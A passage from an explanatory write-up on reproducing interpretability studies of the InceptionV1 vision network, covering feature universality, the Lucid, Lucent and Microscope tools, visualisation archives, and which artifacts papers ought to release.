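The researchers conclude that no single choice of design, training task or data explains universality. For reduced-scale work, though, the Taskonomy and face results are more relevant than the comparison with the larger ImageNet-21K, because a smaller experiment uses less data than standard ImageNet and often fewer kinds of object. These results suggest that narrowing the subject matter of the training data could eliminate more shared features than reducing the number of weights. The researchers didn't test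 this directly, as they didn't train a series of networks on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet.

### The state of the software and archives

Anyone who wants to repeat the original visualisations with Lucid may need an old version of TensorFlow. The example code in KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) stops immediately unless TensorFlow 1 is installed, so it cannot run unchanged on TensorFlow 2, which came out in 2019. Lucent avoids that requirement, but its author has apparently abandoned it, so users may have to repair it themselves.

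OpenAI created Microscope, an archive of pictures of every unit in several commonly studied vision models, which lets people inspect a unit without generating the pictures themselves. Its announcement uses the car detector in mixed4c, unit 447, as an example. Other people could look up that unit and the wheel and window detectors that feed into it, and judge the claim. Anyone relying on Microscope should check that the site still works and save a copy of any page they cite.

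Independent archives also contain visualisations of InceptionV1 units. Shin's *An interactive playground · InceptionV1* has visualisations of more than 1,500 units, made with the technique from *Feature Visualization*. Another archive, which includes the page *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, pairs an optimised image for each unit with the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most, and shows which part of each photograph activates the unit.

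An archive could show more than the photographs that activate a feature most strongly. Gorton divided each feature's activation range into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from each one.

### What a paper should release

Some of the studies above have made repetition much easier. The Circuits researchers published their families of early units as downloadable files, and Gorton published the correction to Lucent's network. Mahner and colleagues released their code along with the dimensions. Kim and colleagues promised to release their code, their autoencoders and all 6,600 annotations. For a comparison between a reference network and a reduced-scale one, other researchers would need the following:

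- **The trained networks.** This means the weights for every seed, including those that gave poor results, and preferably some copies saved during training. A half-width InceptionV1 takes up only about 8 megabytes, so even 20 of them are easy to share.
- **The training procedure.** Besides the code, the paper should give the software versions and starting weights. It should also list the exact training images and labels, since "100 ImageNet classes" could mean 100 dogs or 100 vehicles.
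- **A way to check a port.** The authors should state the range and colour order of the pixels and publish each layer's activations for a few test images.
- **Exact names for units.** These should include the version of InceptionV1 that the units belong to.
- **The autoencoders.** Their settings are not enough, because training another one can produce a different list of features.
- **The matching test.** Others need the photographs or drawings, the similarity measure, and the threshold for a match. They also need the scores of units that failed to match.
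- **The visualisation procedure.** This includes the code, settings and starting noise, as well as the pictures from every run.
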